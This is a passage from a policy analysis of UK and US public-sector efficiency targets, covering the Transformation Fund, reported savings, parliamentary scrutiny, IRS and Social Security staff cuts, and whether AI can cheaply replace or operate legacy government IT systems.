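| Administration budgets | £14.08bn | £14.23bn | £13.89bn | £13.20bn | £12.60bn |
| Fund: digital and AI | £54m | £538m | £321m | – | – |
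| Fund: payments to departing civil servants | £73m | £70m | – | – | – |

Digital and AI projects get £913 million, or 28% of the fund. Most of the rest goes to services such as children's social care and support for pupils with special educational needs. In the first year, the fund set aside more to pay civil servants to leave than for digital projects.

The fund is only part of the upfront money. The review also gives DSIT an extra £1.2 billion for digital priorities and HMRC £500 million for its digital services, though these sums may overlap with the fund. It promises the NHS up to £10 billion for technology by 2028-29, which it describes as an increase of almost 50%. On that basis, only about £3.3 billion of that is new. PA Consulting estimated that digitising health and social care in England would cost £14.75 billion over five years.

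The government provided a fund alongside the budget cuts, and it got the order roughly right. Administration budgets hardly change in cash terms until 2027-28, and the deepest cuts come after the fund has paid out. The Department for Work and Pensions' administration budget, for example, rises from £1,284 million to £1,381 million before falling to £1,076 million in 2029-30.

The cuts have fixed dates, so the risk is that a department's new system arrives late and its budget falls anyway. Universal Credit was more than eight years late. The government also set the size of the cuts before working out which staff it would need. The Institute for Government reports that the civil service's workforce plan, first due in summer 2025, slipped to the end of that year and then to the first half of 2026.

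The November 2025 Budget increased the risk by taking a further £2.8 billion out of planned day-to-day spending in 2028-29, rising to £4.9 billion in 2030-31, according to the LGA's *Autumn Budget 2025*, a briefing for councils. The NHS and the Ministry of Defence can keep and reinvest what they save. In Civil Service World's *Budget 2025* (2025), Helen Miller, the director of the IFS, noted that the money was supposed to come from efficiencies beyond those planned in June. Day-to-day spending would grow by about 0.5% a year after inflation in 2028-29 and 2029-30, instead of about 1%.

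The Treasury raised the target only five months after the Spending Review and almost a year before it would publish the first year's results, so the reason can't have been that departments had shown they could save more. The extra savings aren't specifically AI savings, but a department already relying on AI to meet its June target now has less margin if the technology saves less than expected.

### Keeping the money where it was meant to go

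HM Treasury published departments' efficiency plans alongside the Spending Review. DSIT judged the digital and AI plans credible, provided that departments continued to prioritise digital investment. That condition is hard to meet, because half of the leaders in DSIT's survey had said money for legacy systems frequently went elsewhere.

To try to stop departments diverting this funding, the Government Digital Service and the Treasury ringfenced the main cyber security and legacy programmes and began to monitor how departments use the money, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). They also postponed two January 2026 deadlines, moving the one for tracking these funds to May and the one for a method of measuring the cost of legacy systems to June.

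At the same time, the Treasury is giving departments more freedom over other spending. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury 2025-26* (2026) describes Project RESET, which reduces the Treasury's day-to-day controls and gives more responsibility to the official in charge of each department's budget. This might remove some of the pointless approvals described earlier, such as the board approval for a £90 software licence. It could also make it easier for a department under pressure to spend its unprotected digital money on something else, so the ringfence matters more as the general controls loosen.

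Members of the Scottish Parliament had the same worry in November 2026, when they urged their government to keep funding its invest-to-save scheme, which pays the upfront cost of changes that should save money later. They warned that without this funding, the digital transformation needed for reform might not happen (O'Sullivan, 2026, *MSPs warn public service reform needs upfront investment in digital*).

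### The first year's results

HM Treasury reported in October 2026 that departments had made £9.2 billion of efficiencies and £7.2 billion of other savings in 2025-26. Together these came to 4.1% of their day-to-day budgets, about twice the 2% target. The Treasury attributes this mainly to the NHS, and the health department made £6.4 billion of the efficiencies.

The release also divides the efficiencies by type. The chart's amounts and labels appear to run in the same order, which gives these figures:

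| Type of efficiency | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and service redesign | £2,590m | 28.2% |
| Other | £2,398m | 26.1% |
| Workforce and organisation | £1,934m | 21.0% |
| Markets and competition | £1,364m | 14.8% |
| Estates and condition | £539m | 5.9% |
| Technology and digital transformation | £366m | 4.0% |

Technology is the smallest category, at less than 1% of the £45 billion. But its actual contribution could be much larger, because the categories overlap. The Treasury counts "digital process redesign" under policy and service redesign. An office that used AI to do the same work with fewer people might report the saving under workforce. The "Other" category contains efficiencies that nobody broke down by type, and about 80% of it is a single total from NHS England.

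Even if all the savings under redesign and "other" came from technology, which is very unlikely, technology would account for £5.4 billion, or 58% of the total. That is only about an eighth of £45 billion.

The figures are also net of costs, so good projects look bad at first. The AI tool in the benefits office is £300,000 a year cheaper to run than ten extra assessors but costs £600,000 to connect. It would subtract £300,000 from the office's efficiencies in its first year and add £300,000 in its second. For this reason alone, a government that had just begun to invest heavily in AI could report very small savings from technology.

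The figures could also be too high for other reasons. Departments supplied them, and the National Audit Office hasn't audited them. An efficiency is the difference between what a department spent and what it estimates it would have spent otherwise. Suppose a department spends £100 million, up from £98 million the year before, but estimates that the same work would have cost £110 million without its reforms. It can report an efficiency of £10 million even though its spending rose by £2 million. That may be fair if demand rose, but the result depends on the £110 million, which nobody can observe.

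Some of the Treasury's examples are more concrete. HMRC saved about £26 million by retiring legacy systems and cutting back on software licences and hosting. The Department for Work and Pensions saved about £24 million by improving its online services so that fewer people called. The Cabinet Office saved about £42 million by controlling what departments spent on communications and marketing.

Departments met their first target largely by means other than AI, some of which they can't repeat, such as cancelling a duplicated advertising campaign. This doesn't show that AI has failed, because the Transformation Fund had only £54 million for digital and AI projects that year. The £14 billion target is measured against 2025-26 budgets, so the £9.2 billion already achieved doesn't count towards it. After that, the government expects every department to keep finding savings of at least 1% a year.

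It will soon be harder to see where the savings come from. The October release was a one-off, and from 2026-27 large departments will report their own progress in their annual accounts. The Institute for Government had already found the departments' plans vague in places and couldn't tell whether all the savings were true efficiencies or some were just lower spending. A Treasury requirement that each department report AI and other technology savings separately, alongside the upfront costs, would make it possible to check whether the investment was paying off.

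### What Parliament couldn't find out

In its June 2026 report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee harshly criticised the £45 billion projection. It listed "hype" as one of four barriers to digital government, alongside legacy systems, dependence on a few large suppliers and dependence on foreign technology. It argued that such projections confuse and demoralise civil servants and encourage them to think that over-optimism will be rewarded. That belief could do lasting damage to budgeting. If the Treasury funds a manager who promises to save £10 million over one who honestly expects to save £4 million, managers will soon promise only large savings.

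The committee accepted that the government was spending on digital projects but, unlike most advocates of investment, complained that the records were too poor to show whether it was spending well. Joe Hill of Re:State told the MPs that mapping the spending takes so long that officials don't want to do it every year. The committee wanted every department to publish its digital spending annually. It also wanted 75% of digital spending to come from resource budgets by the end of the Spending Review period, up from 43–46%. That change would fix much of the mismatch between capital budgets and software subscriptions.

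The government replied in October that it couldn't publish annual figures because its financial systems don't allow it, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). It said it would consider how to improve this "over time". It agreed to produce an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on legacy systems, similar to what Re:State had asked for. The Spending Review had already set aside an initial £20 million to modernise how government records its spending.

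Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, objected that ministers were asking taxpayers to pay for technology but could not show where the money went. She also asked who was now in charge, because the government had broken up DSIT in July. DSIT's responsibilities for science and innovation went to the business department, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026).

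Another parliamentary committee, the Public Accounts Committee, questioned the savings themselves. In a letter published as House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, asked the civil service's chief operating officer how the "curiously specific" figure of 26 minutes a day would turn into benefits, and whether those benefits would exceed the cost of licences, training, security and maintenance. A department would need those answers before it could safely accept a lower budget in exchange for AI.

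Poor records of what each department spends on technology weaken every side's case. Nobody can check whether departments that invested more went on to save more, or whether some saved just as much by changing how they worked.

### The Internal Revenue Service

In August 2022 Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax agency, almost $80 billion upfront to spend over ten years. More than half was for enforcing tax law, and about $4.8 billion was for modernising its computer systems. The IRS later lost much of the $80 billion.

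The early results supported the case for investment. The IRS hired about 5,000 people to answer phones, and reported that the average wait during the filing season fell from 27 minutes in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023. The hiring shortened waits without any major advance in technology, though some of the improvement came from the agency's recovery from the pandemic. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, has long pointed out that the agency's main measure of phone service leaves out many of the calls it receives.

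By March 2025 Congress had cancelled about $42 billion of the IRS's $80 billion. The Trump administration was also cutting the agency's staff, and the National Taxpayer Advocate reported in June that the workforce had fallen by 26% since January, from 102,113 to 75,702. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House subcommittee that he expected better IT and AI to help keep tax collection strong, which is close to saying outright that AI can replace funding.

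A tax agency may well need fewer people in the long run. Most tax returns are standard documents that computers already process, and AI could read paper forms, answer simple questions and help choose which returns to audit. But the IRS also lost technology specialists it needed to connect AI to some of the oldest software in the American government.

Cutting staff before an AI tool is ready can cause delays that continue long after the tool arrives. Suppose the benefits office receives 60 claims a day and has 20 assessors who decide three each. It cuts five assessors immediately because the tool will let each of the others decide four and a half, or 67.5 a day in total. But if the tool takes two years to connect, the office decides only 45 claims a day until then and builds up a backlog of 7,500. Once the tool works, the office can decide 7.5 more claims a day than it receives, so clearing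 the backlog takes another four years. Claimants therefore face delays for six years, even though the minister who made the cut was right that AI could replace the five assessors.

The National Taxpayer Advocate acknowledged that the 2025 filing season went smoothly. But the IRS had kept many of the staff it needed for the season until mid-May, so the results didn't show how the smaller workforce would perform. She warned that 2026 would be riskier, with fewer staff and major changes to tax law.

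A filing season can go well for most taxpayers and still hide serious problems, because most returns go through without an employee looking at them. Staff matter most when the system stops a return. In 2025, victims of identity theft were already waiting around 20 months for the IRS to resolve their cases. Tax revenue may also take some time to reflect a loss of auditors, because audits take years.

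Britain has taken the opposite approach with HMRC. Alongside the £500 million for digital services, the Spending Review provides £1.7 billion over four years for 5,500 extra compliance staff and 2,400 extra staff to manage tax debts. The government expects this to help bring in £7.5 billion a year by 2029-30. Both countries are relying on technology, but Britain is using it alongside tax inspectors rather than in place of them. Neither approach has run long enough to compare the results. The British one is easier to afford in tax than in other services because a tax inspector can bring in more than their salary, whereas an extra benefits assessor only costs the treasury money.

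### Social Security's telephone line

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays American pensions and disability benefits, announced in February 2025 that it would cut its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000. Frank Bisignano, who had run a large payments company, took charge in May and promised to improve the service with technology. An AI agent now answers calls to the national phone line and handles some without staff.

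This worked by the agency's figures, which put the average time to answer a call at about 30 minutes in January 2025 and about 7 minutes in September. Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed the agency's claims after her staff made test calls and reported average waits of well over an hour. The SSA's inspector general then examined the figures and found in December that the agency had calculated them correctly.

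Both sides can be right, because the agency counts a caller who accepts a callback as having no wait. Suppose 100 people call. Forty stay on the line for 15 minutes each, and 60 accept a callback that comes 90 minutes later. The agency's average is (40 × 15 + 60 × 0) / 100 = 6 minutes. If the time until the callback counts as waiting, the average is (40 × 15 + 60 × 90) / 100 = 60 minutes, though waiting for a callback is better than spending an hour on hold.

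In July 2025 the SSA also moved about 1,000 employees from its local offices to the telephone line. Both the AI agent and the extra staff would shorten the queue, so we can't tell from the average alone how much each contributed. If the AI agent had fully made up for the departing staff, the SSA would have had little reason to move so many people. By the first section's tests, the move was a workaround, and it suggests that the SSA was still short of staff.

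The transfer may have made other people wait longer, because employees answering the national line can't see visitors or process claims at their local office. A fair test of whether technology replaced the lost staff would need to measure waits at local offices and the number of undecided claims, as well as waits on the telephone line. It would also need to count how many callers got what they needed from the AI agent and how many had to ring again.

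## Whether AI makes it cheaper to replace or work around old systems

If AI could rewrite the IRS's old software, or operate it as a clerk does, the agency would have had less need for the technology specialists it lost. Cheaper ways to replace or work around old systems would also weaken the general case for large upfront spending, because replacing these systems is one of the main things advocates of investment want to fund.

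### What a replacement involves

Before a benefits department writes new code to replace a payment system from the 1980s, someone has to work out what the old code does. MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025), a short paper from a non-profit that does research for the American government, notes that such systems may contain decades of laws and regulations. The new system has to apply them consistently enough to hold up in court. The old code may be the only complete record of these rules, and the people who wrote it may have retired.

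Programmers then write the new system. Other staff move the records and decide what to do about missing dates and about codes whose meaning has changed. Testers run thousands of past claims through the new system and investigate every payment that differs. The department may run and pay for both systems for some months so that it can go back to the old one if the new one fails. It also has to retrain its staff and, if it uses a supplier, write and manage the contract.

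In return, the department pays less for maintenance. DSIT found that legacy systems often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern alternatives. Its evidence is HMRC's contracts for systems written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, so the ratio may not hold for other old software. If the ratio is four, replacing a system that costs £20 million a year to maintain would cut that cost to £5 million. A £100 million replacement would then pay for itself in just under seven years, more than twice the three years the Treasury reportedly wanted.

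American audits suggest that savings can take even longer to appear. The Technology Modernization Fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, reports that agencies expect 24 of these projects to save a total of $1.06 billion, but only 11 have saved anything yet, for a total of $13.5 million. Agencies expect no savings from some projects, since they also replace systems to make them safer or more reliable.

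Ten agencies told the Audit Office of South Australia that upgrading or replacing their legacy systems would cost A$435 million. The state's entire Digital Investment Fund, which also pays for cyber security and AI, is A$326.5 million. Fourteen of the 18 agencies surveyed had only part or none of the money they needed. If AI made replacement much cheaper, the fund could pay for far more of it.

### Translating old code

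A language model can read an old program and explain in plain English what each part does. In MITRE's method, software first splits the program into pieces small enough for a model to handle. The model then turns each piece into comments, diagrams and lists of requirements. Experts can check these before anyone writes new code, when a misunderstood rule is much easier to correct than it would be in a finished system.

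MITRE found the method promising but recommended close supervision for critical systems. Automatic quality scores didn't match experts' opinions of the documents, so someone who understood the old system still had to read them, and few such people remain. GAO identified the 11 federal systems most in need of modernisation and noted that the Treasury's two run on COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer people know. AI would still help, because an expert can usually check an explanation faster than write one.

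In mid-2025 MITRE also called the performance of language models on such old code unproven, but models have improved greatly since. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its programming tool, Claude Code, could analyse COBOL and translate it into modern languages. Shares in IBM, which sells mainframe computers, fell 13.2% in a day. CMC Global's *How AI-Augmented Modernization Reduces Hidden Cost of Old Legacy System* argues that investors misunderstood, because "translation is not modernization".

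CMC Global's point is sound, although it is a software contractor and would lose business if translation were enough. A program that calculates payments overnight in COBOL will still calculate them overnight in Java. A straight translation could change the service as little as the move to the cloud did, though it would let the department hire from a much larger pool of programmers.

Defra, the British environment department, used AI tools to complete nine months of work on old code in four weeks during a pilot with DSIT. The figures come from a letter by DSIT's permanent secretary, Emran Mian, quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Defra's teams then continued without DSIT's help and launched their own programme for legacy applications, and DSIT extended the pilots to four more public bodies.

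The government itself estimated that the work would otherwise have taken nine months, and Mian gave no costs. The work was on code, so the result doesn't show how much faster Defra could move its records or retrain its staff.

Other government results are about everyday programming. The courts service used OpenAI's Codex to cut the effort of fixing a security weakness from hours to minutes, according to its supplier CGI. DSIT's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* covers a trial of AI coding assistants with more than 1,250 licences. Twenty-eight days is about 12% of a 225-day working year, far less than the Defra pilot suggests, though the trial used earlier tools. An executive at the software company Harness said engineers still had to edit 85% of the AI's code, according to ITPro's *UK government programmers trialed AI coding assistants from Microsoft, GitHub, and Google*.

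### More code, but not much more software

The research organisation METR measures AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

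The trend is more certain than the task lengths. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human timings behind METR's estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those timings could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true length of a task estimated at ten hours could be anywhere from about four to 23 hours. Ordinary work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's measure give task lengths 33 times those that OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times those at Google.

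AI does best on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Code translation is unusually easy to check because the old system supplies the answers. A team can run the same million claims through both programs and compare the payments. If the payments differ, the AI can try again without anybody reading the code.

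Comparing the new program with the old one shows whether they do the same thing, but not whether the old one was right. If a 1980s system rounds some payments down by a penny, somebody has to decide whether that is a mistake, a forgotten regulation or the result of a court case. These decisions need judgement and authority, and a system with decades of amendments may require hundreds of them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study tracked 802 developers and compared each one's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for trends across the company. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when developers averaged 44 code changes a month, up from 21. The study's more cautious estimate is that AI use raised output by about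 46%, but the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

For legacy systems, AI's effect on older code matters more than its average effect. When developers started using AI, they made 44% more changes in code collections created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller rise could have been due to chance. The company's oldest code dates from 2012, which is young by government standards. This is discouraging for a department that wants to patch an old system. It is less discouraging for one that wants to replace it, because once somebody has worked out the rules the old system follows, programmers write the replacement as new code, where AI helped more.

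Reviewing became the slow stage. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes, and the share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over much of the work. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, so the company seems to have managed this safely. A department that pays pensions might not accept nearly a third of changes going through without a person checking them, and would then have to hire more reviewers or wait longer.

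In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and found that the gains from AI similarly shrank from one stage to the next. The latest AI tools, together with earlier ones, increased coding activity by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and software releases by only 30%. More new apps reached the app stores, but total app use did not rise. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers attribute the shrinking gains to people still having to review, test and launch software in the same way as before.

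Demirer and colleagues also estimated how easily AI can stand in for human effort in software work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for the first section's min(F, T, O) and infinite for its weighted sum. They put it at 0.25, much closer to complements than to perfect substitutes. If AI effort (A) and human effort (H) have equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration, then

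output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI (A) and human work both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI raises it by only 26% if people do no more than before. The estimate reflects the tools and working methods of the time, and better AI could take over more of the human work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes the same pattern in Goldratt's terms, as an improvement to a stage that was not the bottleneck. It cites data from 1,255 software teams, in which heavy users of AI merged 98% more changes but took 91% longer to review them.

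### What AI could take off a £100 million bill

These findings suggest that the saving on a replacement depends heavily on which steps AI speeds up. If coding makes up a share s of the bill and AI cuts its cost by a fraction r, then

new bill = £100 million × (1 − s × r)

If coding makes up a quarter of a £100 million bill, cutting its cost by 80% reduces the bill to £80 million. The same cut would reduce the bill to £92 million if coding were a tenth of it, and to £68 million if coding were two-fifths. In the first case, the bill would still be £75 million even if coding were free.

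AI can probably help with other steps too. The table below uses invented shares and fairly generous cuts.

| Step | Cost without AI | Cut from AI | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the rules | £15m | 60% | £6m |
| Writing the code | £25m | 80% | £5m |
| Moving the data | £15m | 40% | £9m |
| Testing | £20m | 50% | £10m |
| Running both systems | £10m | None | £10m |
| Retraining staff | £10m | None | £10m |
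| Buying and managing the work | £5m | None | £5m |
| Total | £100m | | £55m |

If AI helps only with coding, testing and data, replacement costs £64 million. If the new system saves £15 million a year on maintenance, the department would recover £80 million in 5.3 years, £64 million in 4.3 and £55 million in 3.7. Even the cheapest version would narrowly miss a three-year payback limit. But better technology would relieve a shortage of money for a department that can raise £60 million but not £100 million, because it could then afford to replace its system.

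The AI itself would cost little. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the main coding tool rose about twentyfold in nine months, to $856 per developer a month. At that rate, the tool would cost about $3 million for a hundred developers over three years.

Finishing sooner may save as much money as cheaper coding. Keeping the old system costs the department an extra £15 million a year in maintenance, so finishing 16 months earlier would save £20 million, as much as cutting the cost of coding by 80%. But faster coding brings the finish forward only if coding is what delays the project. If the department spends a year agreeing a contract and another settling which rules to keep, the programmers may finish early without the project ending any sooner.

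AI could also make the old system cheaper to keep. If ordinary programmers can use AI to understand the COBOL well enough to maintain it, the annual cost might fall from £20 million to £12 million. Replacement would then save only £7 million a year, and the department would take nine years to recover £64 million. In that case, AI would make upfront spending less necessary, even though it has also made the replacement a third cheaper.

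These sums all assume that the project stays within budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues traced the worst overruns to dependencies between parts of a system, which cheaper code does not remove. But cheaper code does make a failed first attempt less expensive. Universal Credit needed a second attempt, and departments could more easily afford one if the first had taken a few months of AI-assisted work rather than several years of a contractor's time.

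### Agents that use the old screens

A department can also leave the old system in place and have an AI agent operate it. The agent looks at an image of the screen, chooses a field or button, types or clicks, then looks again to check the result. The old system doesn't need a modern way of exchanging data, which HMRC's COBOL systems lack without additional software.

Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes, would be well suited to an AI workaround. People can apply online, but DSIT reports that caseworkers then have to enter the same information again in several separate legacy systems. Child protection staff in South Australia also enter data twice because their case system, introduced in 2009, no longer fits their work.

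The idea of using software robots to work around old systems is older than generative AI. Hunt and Green (2019), in *Getting robot help with legacy software*, described Defra's interest in these robots and pointed out that "old software isn't necessarily bad software". The robots typically follow a fixed script, so they can stop working when a button moves or an unexpected message appears. An AI agent can read the message and often work out what to do, so it is useful for many more tasks. Published figures on what these agents cost governments and how often they make mistakes are hard to find.

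A rough calculation shows why agents appeal to a department without capital. If caseworkers retype 100,000 applications a year and spend 15 minutes on each, the work takes 25,000 hours, occupies about 15 people and costs around £680,000. An agent that cost £500,000 to set up and £100,000 a year to run would pay for itself in under a year, if the department could use the freed staff elsewhere or leave their posts empty.

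The agent costs far less than a £100 million replacement, but the department still pays £20 million a year to maintain the old system. So an agent is worth buying if retyping is what delays claims, but it does little for a department whose main problem is the maintenance bill. The agent also needs supervision, because if it gets 1% of applications wrong, staff will have to find 1,000 incorrect records a year among 99,000 correct ones.

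### Whether workarounds store up trouble

Critics say this approach adds to technical debt. Once an agent depends on a set of old screens, any change to those screens can break it. If ten teams each built an agent, the system would be even harder to replace, because whoever replaced it would have to find out what all ten agents do. Agents that work well may also remove the pressure to replace the system. If old systems get attention mainly when something breaks, as Re:State argues, an agent that hides the daily inconvenience could keep one running for another decade.

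The security objection is more serious. Seven of the 11 federal systems on GAO's list have known security weaknesses. An agent that works across several systems needs access to all of them, so an attacker who took control of it could reach more records than one clerk can. AI is also making weaknesses easier to find. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a British government pilot in which agents found possible weaknesses far faster than people could confirm them, and staff still had to repair the ones they confirmed. Some legacy systems can't be updated, so staff can't repair their weaknesses.

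Rewriting old code with AI carries security risks. Defra's *Security* guidance warns that AI-written code can contain common flaws and must pass the same checks as any other code. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, adds in *The public sector's legacy burden* that secrecy may be the only real defence for some old programs, so a department has to be careful about which AI tools it uses on them.

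Those who favour workarounds can reply that a department with no money for a replacement is choosing between an agent and clerks who use the same insecure software. An agent that pays for itself in a year is worth having even if the department replaces the system after three. A good log of the agent's work would also record how staff handle unusual cases, which is part of what a replacement team needs to learn.

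This reply is convincing on staff time but much less so on security. A department can limit the debt by giving each agent an owner and an end date, but it can't make an unsupported system safe by having an agent use it instead of staff. DSIT seems to have reached a similar view of its priorities. In May 2026 it closed some of its internal AI pilots to speed up the replacement of outdated systems, which it called "our most urgent task", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

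### Why Britain has no list of what to fix first

Even with cheaper replacements, a government has to decide which systems to tackle first. The Public Accounts Committee wanted DSIT to identify the legacy systems across government that most needed attention because they caused inefficiency. In the 21 May 2026 letter that described the Defra pilot, Mian explained why DSIT couldn't produce a prioritised list.

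One reason was poor data. DSIT's records of legacy systems were incomplete and left out the NHS, the police and local councils. They dated from 2024, and nobody had updated them to show which systems departments had since repaired and which had got worse. A minister told the House of Lords that DSIT had suspended the reporting in 2025 because of the burden on departments (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

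Mian's other reason would apply even if the data were complete. DSIT scored each system by how severe its problems were, and he wrote that severity "does not reliably indicate" where manual workarounds and duplicated effort are greatest. For example, an unsupported database that nobody uses may score worse than a supported system whose clumsy screens waste a great deal of staff time. Hausmann and colleagues drew the same distinction between the largest distortion and the one that binds.

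It is a fair defence of not ranking systems by severity, but a weak one for not knowing where staff lose time. A department could cheaply ask its caseworkers which systems they retype data into, and count the hours this takes. DSIT instead plans to collect departments' priorities through its reviews of their digital work, and to take longer to improve the data than the six months the committee recommended.

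An American bill introduced in April 2026 would require agencies to make this inventory, listing every legacy system they use, and to plan each system's replacement or retirement. CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026) links the bill to a July 2025 GAO audit, which found that agencies had finished modernising only three of the ten most critical systems GAO had identified in 2019. The agencies had known for six years which systems to fix, so the lack of a list did not cause the delay.

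AI may make the order in which teams repair systems matter less. A team that picks the wrong system loses most of a year when a repair takes nine months. If AI cuts that to four weeks, the team can try several repairs and measure which ones save staff time. Defra could now do this without waiting for DSIT's data.
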